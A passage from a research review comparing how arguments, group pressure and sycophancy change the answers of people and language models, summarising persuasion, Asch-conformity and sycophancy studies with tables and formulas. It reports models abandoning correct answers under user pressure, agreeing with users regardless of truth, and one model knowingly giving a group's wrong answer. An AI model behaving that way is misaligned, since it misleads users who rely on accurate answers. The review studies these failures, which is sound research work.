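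Confidence protected people mainly when they were right. Combining the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that AI persuaders would talk people out of a right answer 82% of the time at 50% confidence and 60% of the time at 90%. For people who began with a wrong answer, the correction rate fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range. Persuaders were therefore more successful when arguing for the truth if people were confident, but there was almost no difference if people were unsure. The opposite pattern appeared in the two small models that gave up right answers about three times as often as they corrected wrong ones. However, the models' users pushed in the same way whether the model was right or wrong, while the AI persuaders could give real reasons for a true answer.

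The results extended beyond students to adults recruited online. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 63% of those who began with the right answer to give it up, while human persuaders persuaded 33%. Average confidence was about 90%, but participants knew that the persuaders had given correct advice on at least half of the earlier questions.

### How the error rates compare

The human figures fall within the range for models. The closest human counterpart to telling a model "You are wrong!" is a one-line hint, which led 17% of confident students to give up the right answer. The corresponding rates for models were 8% for Gemini 3 Pro, 23% for GPT-5.2 and 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With full arguments, 42% of the students gave up the right answer, and paid quiz takers lost a net 22% of their right answers after persuasion by Claude. Among models, GPT-4 lost 20.7% in the original test,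 GPT-4o-mini's error rate on general knowledge was 16%, and Llama 3.2-3B gave up nearly all its right answers.

The students look more persuadable than they would on the models' questions because their own questions were harder. Xu and colleagues chose straightforward questions for the models, whereas Jones and colleagues wanted questions for the students that people often get wrong. Few adults would change their answer about their country's capital as easily as an intuition about probability.

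95% confidence also means different things in the two cases. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. A 95% confident student who knew this would have had good reason to listen to an adviser. GPT-4o's 95% was a probability calculated from its output, and Huang and colleagues used it to select questions for other models, whose own confidence may have been much lower.

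Checking the models after every turn also makes them look worse than the people, who gave one final answer after a conversation. A single wrong answer counted as a failure, even if the model might have recovered later. The paid quiz takers' figure excludes errors they would have made without persuasion, but the model figures do not. These differences could not explain Llama 3.2-3B's near-total failure, but they make the comparison between people and the more robust models too uncertain to rank them.

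## The same arguments and the same group pressure given to people and models

Much of that uncertainty comes from giving people and models different questions. A few studies at least partly avoid this problem by showing people and models the same arguments, measuring both sides of one conversation, or repeating a famous group-pressure experiment with models. Some of them find larger effects on people, and others find larger effects on models. In two of the studies, changing the task description moved a model's answers by more than 50 percentage points, even though the argument or the group stayed the same.

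### Replies that changed a forum poster's mind

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards a delta (Δ) to the comment that persuaded them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta. Eight models read each post with one reply at a time and judged, as if they were the poster, whether the reply had changed their view.

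Chen and colleagues measured agreement between models and posters with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of replies on which the model and the poster agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if their judgements were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, pₑ is 0.5 however many replies a model accepts. The kappas ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, so these models agreed with the posters on about 54% and 59% of replies, compared with 50% expected by chance.

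Low agreement doesn't show whether a model accepts too many arguments or too few. That can be worked out from the published error rates, which are shares of all judgements. The posters accepted 50% of the replies by construction. Subtracting the successful replies that a model rejected and adding the unsuccessful ones that it accepted gives the model's own rate:

accepted = 50 − missed persuasions + false acceptances

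For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, this is 50 − 8.0 + 37.6, or 79.6%. The table also separates the replies that had persuaded the poster from those that had not.

| Model and role | Accepted, all replies | Accepted, successful replies | Accepted, unsuccessful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the poster | 79.6% | 84.0% | 75.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 as the poster | 50.1% | 56.6% | 43.6% |
| GLM-4.7 as the poster | 32.5% | 38.2% | 26.8% |
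| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as an observer | 20.4% | 23.6% | 17.2% |

The posters' 50% doesn't measure how easily forum users change their minds, because the researchers picked one success and one failure for every pair. Gemini's 80% is therefore no evidence that it is easier to persuade than people are. The rates are more useful for comparing models. Given identical arguments, Gemini accepted about two and a half times as many as GLM-4.7.

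The low kappas are also weaker evidence than they look that models differ from people. Each delta records one person's reaction, and someone else with the same opinion might not have been persuaded by the same reply. Chen and colleagues compared the models only with the original posters, so it is unclear whether another person standing in for the poster would do better than 59%. Some of the "unsuccessful" replies may also have begun a longer exchange that did change the poster's mind. Every pair of models, however, agreed with each other more closely (kappas from 0.19 to 0.55) than any model agreed with the posters.

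Long replies and replies with links did better with both posters and models. Replies that brought in new vocabulary, a rough sign of new ideas, also did better with posters, while replies that stayed close to the wording of the post did better with models. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded posters 42% of the time and models 24%, but only about 1% of replies (roughly 60) were of this kind. Agreement between models and posters did not differ consistently between posts about facts, values and policy.

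The model is prompted to play the person who wrote the post, which limits what these results show about its own stance. The model never stated the post's opinion itself and may disagree with it from the start, in which case accepting a reply takes no persuasion. It could also portray an easily swayed poster without changing its own stance. To test the model's own stance, researchers would first elicit it and then use only posts the model agreed with.

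The models judged every reply a second time as outside observers, predicting whether it had changed the poster's mind. All eight accepted fewer replies in this role, and Gemini's rate fell from 79.6% to 20.4%. Gemini changed its judgement on 59% of replies. Its acceptance rate also fell by about 59 percentage points, so nearly all of the changes were from acceptance to rejection. Random variation can't explain this, because Gemini repeated its own judgement at least 96% of the time when the researchers reran the test in the poster's role. Chen and colleagues suggest the cause is sycophancy, since a model playing the poster has the argument addressed to it. People tend to make the opposite error, expecting a message to influence others more than it influences them.

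### Both sides of one conversation

An assigned role also complicates an experiment that measured both a person and a model in the same debate. Jiang, Guo and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 people in the United States and gave each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. GPT-4o was assigned the side opposite the participant's, and the two debated for at least ten minutes. In one version, GPT-4o also had personal information about the participant. Instead of debating, a control group read a statement of the opposing case and could search the web.

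The participants and GPT-4o both gave ratings on a nine-point scale, which the researchers compressed to five points, so each step on the five-point scale equals 25 points out of 100. The table shows the average size of the change, regardless of direction.

| Condition | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Read an opposing statement | 19 | No model took part |
| Debated GPT-4o | 22 | 30 |
| Debated GPT-4o with personal information | 23 | 37 |

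On these raw figures, the standard debate moved GPT-4o only somewhat further than it moved people. Subtracting the control group's change leaves about 3 points for people and 30 for GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues conclude that human opinions barely shifted while the model's answers changed substantially.

The subtraction affects the results for people and GPT-4o differently. People in the control group read an opposing argument, so subtracting their change removes both that argument's effect and any spontaneous change. The control condition included no model, so the researchers counted the model's change there as zero and subtracted nothing for spontaneous change in GPT-4o.

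For people, the remaining 3 points are the extra effect of a debate over a written statement. That is close to the 2.7 points by which the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o exceeded the effect of a written message in the UK experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, although those experiments counted only movement towards the persuader's side. The 3-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly −5 to 12 points. The participants may therefore have been about as persuadable as people in other studies.

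The prompt set GPT-4o's stance. GPT-4o and the participant started about 3.5 steps apart on average, out of a possible 4, so GPT-4o must usually have begun at or near one end of the scale. Nearly any variation in its answer would then count as movement towards the participant. Some of the movement may also have been GPT-4o dropping its assigned role, as models seemed to do in Ko and Geiping's debates. On average, it moved towards neutral but did not cross to the participant's side.

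In a sizeable minority of debates, the participant changed position more than GPT-4o did. The two moved closer together or swapped sides in 141 of the 166 debates. GPT-4o moved more in 90 of these, and the participant moved more in 43.

Emotional appeals worked better on GPT-4o than the forum results suggest. About 40% of them led it to shift its position in its next reply, based on a model's classification of the transcripts. The models in the forum study were judging a stranger's comment on somebody else's post, while GPT-4o was replying to the person whose feelings were at issue.

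### Models that stand in for people

To study persuasion cheaply, researchers often have a model play the person being persuaded. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model's stance changes the way people's attitudes do. Human participants discussed claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5, and rated the claim from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each GPT-5 message, and after the conversation.

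The researchers sorted 84 of these conversations into two groups by how the ratings changed over time. In 44 of them, people ended up only about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average. In the other 40, they moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted partway back. The average across both groups, about 23 points, may describe few of the participants. The sorting method produces separate groups even when people vary smoothly, so there may not be two distinct types of person, but either way, people differed greatly in how far they moved.

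The prompted models responded strongly to repetition without any argument. In one test, the persuader only repeated on every turn that the claim was true, or that it was false. Two kinds of prompted model moved 8 and 10 points further in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved the model by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one. Against one kind of prompted model, repetition was more persuasive than any of five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

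People would probably respond much less to repetition, but Moore and colleagues did not measure this, because GPT-5 was the persuader in all their human experiments. Jones and colleagues showed, using one-line hints, that a bare assertion does have some effect on people.

Arguing for a claim could also move the prompted models much further than arguing against it. One of them moved 92 points when GPT-5 argued that people with criminal convictions should regain the right to vote, but did not move at all when it started from the opposite view and GPT-5 argued against the claim. Across 27 claims, the difference between the two directions averaged 15 points for one kind of prompted model and 24 for the other.

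As an alternative, Moore and colleagues built a simulated person whose beliefs are linked probabilities. For example, the belief that short videos harm attention supports the claim that social media make people stupid. Each argument raises or lowers the probabilities of the beliefs it concerns. Repetition changed the simulated person's beliefs less than arguments did. GPT-5.4 rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for the prompted models.

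The prompted models predicted where a particular person would end up almost as well as the alternative did. In a test with one claim and its related beliefs, their average error was about 14.5 points, compared with 14.3 for the alternative. Using the answers of another person who had started with similar beliefs gave an error of 15.1. A prompted model can thus finish near a plausible human answer even when it doesn't react to the conversation as a person would, and a study that measures only the first and last answers would not detect the difference.

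### Asch's experiment with people

People also change their answers when nobody gives them an argument. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Several other people in the room, who were secretly working for him, answered first. On some trials they all gave the same wrong answer, and the participant repeated it about a third of the time, although the right answer was easy to see.

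In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 participants, each in a group with five confederates, and found an error rate of 33%. Paying participants for right answers lowered it to 25%. They also had the confederates agree on answers to political statements, and participants conformed 38% of the time.

That is a large shift in political opinions compared with the one-point effect of a campaign advertisement. But a participant may go along with a group in public and still disagree in private. Some evidence suggests that the change can last. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* describes a study by Levitan and Verhulst in which people's political attitudes stayed changed after they interacted with a group that unanimously opposed them. The same article notes that attempts to replicate Asch's work have had mixed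 success.

These results weaken the premise that people do not easily abandon their positions. People changed a third of their answers to an easy question without being given any reasons, a larger share than many models changed after several turns of argument.

### Groups of scripted participants

Researchers put a model through the same test by writing the other participants' answers into its prompt. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) gave 11 older models reasoning questions that six other participants had apparently all answered wrongly. The largest models from five families changed an average of 23.5% of the answers they had got right alone, ranging from 10.0% for Llama 3.1 to 39.7% for Gemma 2. The small Qwen2-7B changed 95.3%. The questions were hard, so trusting a unanimous group was more reasonable here than in Asch's test.

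The models could also discount a group's answers too much. In another version, the six participants answered several questions wrongly and then answered the last one correctly. The five large models got that last question wrong 47.2% of the time, although they had answered it correctly alone. Jones and colleagues found that students who got no feedback hardly reacted to an assistant's bad record, but the questions were too hard for the students to spot its mistakes easily.

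*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) compared models directly with published results for people. The study tested 12 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions on science and logic, plus a text version of Asch's line-comparison task. Seven scripted participants gave the same wrong answer, and the study counted only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own. The human figures in the table come from Asch's 1951 study and a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues.

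| The other participants | People | Models answering at once | Models told to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| All wrong, from the target's own group | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| All wrong, from another group | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| All wrong except one | 5.5% | 14.1% | 6.0% |

Models conformed less than half as often as people when everyone else was wrong. Group membership shifted models' answers in the same direction as people's, but by much less. The group labels could be as meaningless as "Group Blue" and "Group Green". When the prompt described the model as an AI assistant, it followed a wrong majority of AI assistants 17.4% of the time and a wrong majority of humans 11.8%.

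A single ally who gave the right answer removed most of the pressure on Asch's participants but made no difference to models on average. The four largest models conformed slightly less with an ally, and five of the smaller ones conformed more. Without reasoning, small and medium models mostly kept giving the wrong answer until about as many participants gave the right answer as the wrong one.

The comparison mixes tasks, since the people judged lines and the models mostly answered exam questions. On the line task, five of the 12 models conformed more often than people did, and all five had 8 billion parameters or fewer. But these models had trouble judging the lines, which Soffer and colleagues drew as rows of equals signs. Models with up to 4 billion parameters picked the right line only 48% of the time when answering alone, compared with 33% for guessing among three lines.

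Counting only correctly answered questions does not fully remove this problem. Suppose a model can reliably answer 22% of the questions and picks one of three options at random on the rest. It will get 22% + 78%/3, or 48%, right, and more than half of those answers will be right by chance. If the model then follows seven other participants on those questions, it isn't giving up an answer it could reliably produce. Models with at least 27 billion parameters got 96% of the lines right alone, and none of them conformed as often as Asch's participants.

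### Repeated answers from frontier models

Much more capable models can still change their answers substantially when several answers are acceptable. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six models in October 2026, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times, which showed the words it used on its own. It then chose between such words in multiple-choice questions, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading other participants' answers. These participants were fictitious and all chose the word the model had chosen less often.

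The measure is the share of trials in which the model picks the group's word, minus the share in which it picks that word when answering alone. Random variation between single answers therefore doesn't count as conformity, as it would in a simple flip rate. The table gives the average shift after ten other participants had answered.

| Word the group chose | Average shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
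| A word the model had also used often | 49 |
| A new word with nearly the same meaning | 30 |
| A new word with a partly similar meaning | 24 |
| A new word with a very different meaning | 0 |

The shift averaged 49 points and ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single other participant produced a 22-point shift, and the shift hardly grew with more than five others.

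One sentence described how a student felt on seeing trigonometry problems in an exam. When it answered alone, GPT-6 Sol always preferred "dread" to "anxiety". After five other participants had chosen "anxiety", it chose that word 96% of the time. It never chose "excitement", however many participants had chosen it. The 96% flip rate exaggerates the change, because "dread" and "anxiety" mean nearly the same thing. Wang and Koch found that the distance between positions also limited the effect of arguments about moral dilemmas.

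Asch's participants faced a plainly wrong answer, so the nearest equivalent here is a word that clashes with the sentence. On those questions, the frontier models' shift was zero, while Asch's participants went along with the group on about a third of trials. The large shifts came on questions where neither word was a mistake and the other participants' choice was a reasonable hint about which one the questioner wanted. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did not test people, who might also switch readily between near-synonyms.

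### Telling the model which experiment it is in

A model's training data may include accounts of Asch's experiment and how its participants behaved. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested whether this affects the results. Five scripted participants gave a wrong answer before the model's turn. Some prompts called the exercise a routine group task, while others told the model that it was taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. Bose also wrote a version that replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols, which were unlikely to appear in the models' training data.

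| Model | Lines, unnamed | Lines, named | Symbols, unnamed | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |

None of the three models conformed to any meaningful extent without the name. With it, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, conformed far more often than people do. In its conforming answers, it gave the correct length and then explained that it was going along with the group, so it had not misjudged the lines. The model seems to have produced the result it predicted for the experiment. The word "conformity" may also have worked as an instruction to conform, which Bose could test by giving the task a false name.

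The Llama models needed more prompting to conform, so Bose added a sentence describing the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony. Llama 3.3 70B then conformed on 46.2% of the named line trials but only 3.8% of the named symbol trials. Since the two tasks have the same structure, the difference is probably due to the model's memorization of the original experiment. With the same sentence, gpt-oss-120B conformed on 96.7% and 85.8% of trials, so its behaviour depended much less on familiar material.

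Soffer and colleagues' prompts did not name Asch either, yet their models conformed 13.3% of the time. The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the difference between their result and Bose's. Bose's models seem to have received the line lengths as numbers, since gpt-oss-120B's answers mention a line of 15 units, and comparing numbers is easy for a language model. In Soffer and colleagues' study, each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. People also conform more when the lines are closer in length, but Asch's participants followed the group in a third of their answers even though the right line was easy to see.

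## Whether a changed answer is a changed attitude

In the conformity experiments, gpt-oss-120B and perhaps some of Asch's participants gave the group's answer without misjudging the lines. The same problem arises in persuasion experiments, because a target can change its answer without changing its view. Researchers usually suspect experimenter demand in people and sycophancy in models.

### Pleasing the researcher

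*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) defines experimenter demand as arising when participants try to please the researcher by confirming the hypothesis. A control group doesn't remove it, because someone who has just read an op-ed can guess which answer would confirm the hypothesis, while someone in the control group has no such cue. Any answer changed to please the researcher therefore becomes part of the measured effect.

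Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for demand by telling participants what the researchers expected. They reran five published designs with more than 12,000 people. In one, people read that a white supremacist group wanted to hold a rally, with or without an emphasis on free speech, and said whether they would allow it. Some participants learned nothing about the hypothesis, while others received a hint or read it in full. In one survey, the researchers told some people to expect a positive effect and others a negative one. The test compares two treatment effects:

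demand effect = (treated − control, among people told the hypothesis) − (treated − control, among people told nothing)

Some people can evidently give the answers a researcher expects when they are paid to, but they don't seem to do so otherwise. Mummolo and Peterson found that telling participants the hypothesis did not make the effects in their experiments larger. They then offered some participants 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, this raised the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and about 5 in another, but it made no detectable difference in two samples from the survey company Qualtrics.

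People who worked out the hypothesis unaided could still have inflated the results. To check, the researchers looked at how those who had correctly guessed the purpose of one experiment responded to the next. The effect on them was 6 points larger than on everyone else, a difference within the margin of error. They made up 38% of the sample, so even if the whole difference came from demand, it would add only two or three points to an average effect of about 18.

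Inattention may explain part of this result. Many participants, especially in the Qualtrics samples, could not pick the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after reading it. A blog post, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), relays the objection that demand effects are absent only because participants aren't paying attention. The objection matters more for conversations with AI systems, because people spent nine minutes writing replies and could hardly miss which view the AI was arguing for.

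Two other studies deliberately created experimenter demand to see how much it could distort results. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) estimated bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations in 11 classic tasks. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) pushed the two groups being compared in opposite directions, but even this never eliminated or reversed an effect, in the laboratory or online.

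A bias of 0.13 standard deviations would be about a third of the effect that Velez and colleagues found for an open conversation about basic income. Their earlier test on social media also suggests that demand doesn't explain the whole effect, since the chatbot moved people's attitudes while hiding its aim. Viewers of campaign advertisements would probably have moved by more than one point if they had been eager to please. Demand may therefore account for a few of the 9 to 13 points that AI conversations produce, but probably not for most of them.

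### Agreeing with the speaker

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to, whether or not that person is right. It is hard to distinguish from reasonable updating, because a user who says "I think the answer is B" has given some evidence for B, however weak.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separated the two by changing who holds the opinion. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. They asked again after adding that a named third party believed in the outcome, and again after replacing that person with "I". Any extra change in the probability in the last version is due to the opinion being the user's.

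They measured movement in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. A rise of 0.40 takes a model from a probability of 50% to about 60%. The first two columns of figures in the table add up only roughly to the third.

| Model | Shift from a third party's opinion | Extra shift when the opinion is the user's | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
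| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Only about a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's shift depended on the opinion being the user's, but all of the small Llama model's shift did. Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning one outsider's opinion and no dissent may hint at what the user thinks. The third-party column could therefore also include some sycophancy.

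Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a similar test on four frontier models, using exam questions that the models had answered correctly. They added one sentence supporting a wrong answer and varied its source. The models switched to the wrong answer more often when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed acquaintance, but much more often when it came from a professor or a textbook than from the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

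The researchers also told the model either that the user would read its reply and could respond, or that only an independent grader would read it. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both versions. The grader version is close to asking Asch's participants to write their answers down in private, so the result suggests that the models were not agreeing with the user while holding back a better answer. But both versions also told the model that only accuracy counted towards its score, which gave it little reason to seek the user's approval. A habit of agreeing, learned in training, could also operate whether or not the user sees the answer.

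Models that resist users' suggestions also tend to resist those from credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. In half of these cases, the suggestion was right and the model's first answer was wrong. Both models followed the source only about a quarter more often than the user, so the lower figures for Opus 5 reflect a general tendency to keep its first answer more than good judgement about which suggestions to trust.

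Shapira and colleagues found a partial explanation in two smaller open models. They set to zero the 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that seemed to contribute most to sycophancy. The models then gave way to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. When the researchers searched separately for the parameters behind accepting credible sources, about a third were the same. By comparison, repeating the sycophancy search on new examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so the parameters behind the two tendencies overlap only in part.

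Yielding to a doubt may also differ from yielding to an opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, traced the effect of a user's stated opinion to a few attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a separate set of heads suppressed the model's original answer. That question contains no argument or alternative answer, yet *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it changed 4 to 11% of answers, compared with 15 to 34% when the user asserted something false.

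In tests of models that handle images as well as text, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that simply stating the wrong answer as a fact worked 58% of the time, more than appealing to authority (45%) or to what other people think (40%). Presenting the answer as a belief or a conviction worked even less often. If the models were trying to please the user, strong feeling would presumably have swayed them most, so they seem instead to have taken the flat statement as information. The ranking of authority conflicts with the result from Shapira and colleagues, perhaps because the models and the wording differed.

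### Going along with the task

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how closely a model's answers follow the user's apparent view when the user offers no new evidence. They used about 11,000 prompts on 349 propositions, with tones ranging from sceptical to credulous. Other models then estimated how probable the user and the tested model each seemed to find the proposition. For each proposition, the researchers fitted a line:

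log-odds(model's answer) = α + β × log-odds(user's prompt)

The score is 100 times the average β. Suppose a user goes from sounding undecided to sounding 90% sure. A model with a score of 28 would shift its answer from 50% to about 65%, while a model with a score of zero would not change its answer.

In ordinary conversation, leading models in August 2026 scored from about zero (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). Every model went along with the user more when the user assigned a task instead of discussing the claim. Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19, and the leading models' scores ranged from 17 to 70. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered, so ordinary helpfulness does little to justify the difference.

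The tone of a conversation can matter even more. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), one model agreed with the user 93% of the time when the prompt presented the user as a casual friend, 5% under a neutral framing and 2% under an expert framing. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite likewise accepted far more arguments when it played the forum poster than when it judged them as an observer. In both cases, the setting affected the answer more than anything said about the topic.

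These results make high flip rates in debates harder to interpret, but sycophancy does not explain all the movement. In Wang and Koch's study of moral dilemmas, newer models resisted false claims about their earlier answers but still responded to real arguments, as one would expect if they were weighing reasons. The evidence from exam questions may not carry over to such dilemmas, because Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the same components produce excessive agreement with a user's moral views.

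### Whether later behaviour changes

Actions are a useful second test, because a person or model that has only said what someone wanted to hear has less reason to act on it later. The donations in the UK experiments suggest that people act on persuasion, at least for a while. In the debates that Geng and colleagues ran, models' decisions also changed, but these changes did not match the changes in their stated positions.

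Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation*, asked whether persuasion on one subject affects how an AI agent carries out a later, unrelated job. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser. The experiment had three conditions:

- In the first, the agent went straight to the task.
- In the second, it first had a neutral exchange, for example about a cookie recipe.
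- In the third, it read a one-sentence argument against its stance on a topic such as climate geoengineering.

After the neutral exchange or the argument, the agent also completed three commitment steps. It said whether it agreed with the target position, restated that position in its own words, and named a consideration it would apply in future.

To measure how persuadable each agent was, the researchers asked for its stance before the argument, immediately afterwards, and again after eight unrelated questions. They counted persuasion as persistent if the stance changed and stayed changed. The table compares runs that used no persuasion tactic to the average across five tactics, such as citing evidence or an authority.

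| Model | Changed at first, no tactic | Changed at first, with a tactic | Stayed changed, no tactic | Stayed changed, with a tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 80.1% | 89.0% | 51.5% | 66.5% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 38.3% | 48.2% | 32.7% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2% | 72.5% | 86.7% | 72.2% |

GPT-4.1-nano lastingly changed two thirds of its stances after receiving an argument, but subtracting the baseline rate of change without an argument leaves 15 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B changed its stance less often when it received an argument than when it didn't. If the baseline runs included the commitment steps, these may explain much of the change, since asking an agent to restate a position is a strong hint about which one to adopt.

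The agents then did coding or web research, with GPT-4.1-nano as the main model. After the persuasive exchange, they spent an average of 96 seconds on web research and visited 2.4 websites, compared with 61 seconds and 2.1 websites after the neutral one. Coding took 25 seconds instead of 51, and the revisions were larger. Jeong and colleagues interpret these differences as an effect of persuasion on later work.

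Results from the condition with no prior exchange make this interpretation doubtful. Agents that went straight to the task spent 83 seconds on web research, visited 2.5 websites, and finished coding in 21 seconds. On most measures they resembled the agents that had read an argument, and the neutral exchange produced the unusual behaviour. Within the persuasion condition, web research was similar whether or not agents changed their stance. Those that did averaged 5.3 different pages, and those that didn't averaged 5.2.

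More persuadable agents did not reliably change their behaviour more. The researchers compared the rate of persistent stance change with the change in later behaviour for each combination of persuasion tactic and persona (a short description of the agent's style), and found no clear relationship on any measure of coding or web research. The test was unlikely to detect one. With GPT-4.1-nano, the rate of persistent change ranged only from about 61% to 75%, while the time spent on a task varied widely from run to run.

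Even a precise null result would be little evidence of whether the agents had really changed their stances, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks unrelated to the arguments. We would not expect a person who came to support geoengineering to write different code either. A better test would give the agent a decision that the new stance should affect, without reminding it of the argument. In a further experiment, the researchers told agents directly that they believed or disbelieved a claim and should act accordingly. Agents told they believed the claim made 3.2 searches on average, and those told they disbelieved it made 4.4, so a stance can affect even unrelated work when agents are told to act on it.

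### Whether the change lasts

Whether a person's changed answer lasts is some evidence of whether it was sincere. Coppock notes that effects may fade because participants say what the researcher wants right after a message but feel no such pressure days later. On this view, the 44% of the effect that remained after ten days is the more trustworthy part. Participants might still remember which answer the researchers had seemed to want, so in the op-ed experiment Coppock showed half the sample an additional op-ed, which made a negligible difference.

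For models, the result depends on what "later" means. Geng and colleagues define a change in stated belief as a move from P(y | x, ∅) to P(y | x, c), where y is the answer, x is the question, c is the accumulated context and ∅ is an empty one. A new conversation with no saved memory starts from the empty context again, which gives a persistence ratio of exactly zero:

γ(new conversation) = [P(y | x, ∅) − P(y | x, ∅)] / [P(y | x, c) − P(y | x, ∅)] = 0

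If the same conversation moves on to other matters, d, the argument stays in the context:

γ(same conversation) = [P(y | x, c, d) − P(y | x, d)] / [P(y | x, c) − P(y | x, ∅)]

Suppose a model supports a policy 20% of the time before reading an argument and 70% of the time afterwards. After eight unrelated questions in the same conversation, it supports the policy 65% of the time. In a new conversation with those questions but no argument, it supports the policy 20% of the time. The share of the initial change that remains is 45/50, or 0.9, in the original conversation and zero in the new one. Both ratios are correct, because the argument is still in the model's context in the first case and absent in the second. Researchers can't remove an argument from a person's memory, so neither ratio is exactly comparable to the one measured in people.

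The figures from Jeong and colleagues give a rough ratio of lasting to initial effect within one conversation. For GPT-4.1-nano, persuasion added 9 percentage points to the share of stances that changed at first and 15 to the share that stayed changed, a ratio of about 1.7. For Mistral Nemo, the ratio was about 1.1. Both ratios are above 1, meaning the effect grew, because persuaded agents returned to their original stance less often than baseline agents did. In a fresh conversation, the ratio is zero if the model and its settings stay the same, and no experiment is needed to establish this. Jeong and colleagues relied on this when they restarted their agents between trials to prevent carryover.

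If an assistant saves the whole conversation to memory and retrieves it next week, the ratio could be close to 1 again. If it saves only a note that it now supports the policy, it keeps the conclusion but loses the reasons. That note might still be enough to sway some models, since false claims about its previous answers easily swayed GPT-4o. The length of the delay doesn't itself matter, because a model does not forget between messages.

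A ratio of zero doesn't show that the change was insincere while it lasted. A person who couldn't form new memories might be sincerely persuaded at lunch and return to their old view by dinner. Fading is therefore weaker evidence of insincerity in models than in people, who can change their answers back because they no longer feel pressure to please.

### Answers put together on the spot

The contrast between people and models may also assume too much about people. In the weighted-sum model of attitudes, which Coppock takes from the political scientist John Zaller and others, people do the weighing when they hear a survey question, so they don't need to have an answer beforehand. Coppock therefore allows that a survey experiment may change an underlying attitude or only make one response temporarily more likely.

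On this account, an advertisement affects a person somewhat as added text affects a model, by changing what goes into the next answer. The account also explains why question wording matters so much. If unstable answers show that models have no real attitudes, they should also count as evidence that people have none.

People and models differ, however, in what they retain. A person who learns something from an op-ed can use it in later conversations and on other questions, even after forgetting most of the article. Half the effect of the op-eds remained after thirty days. A model without saved memory carries nothing from the argument into its next conversation.

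## Why a standard deviation means different things for people and for a model

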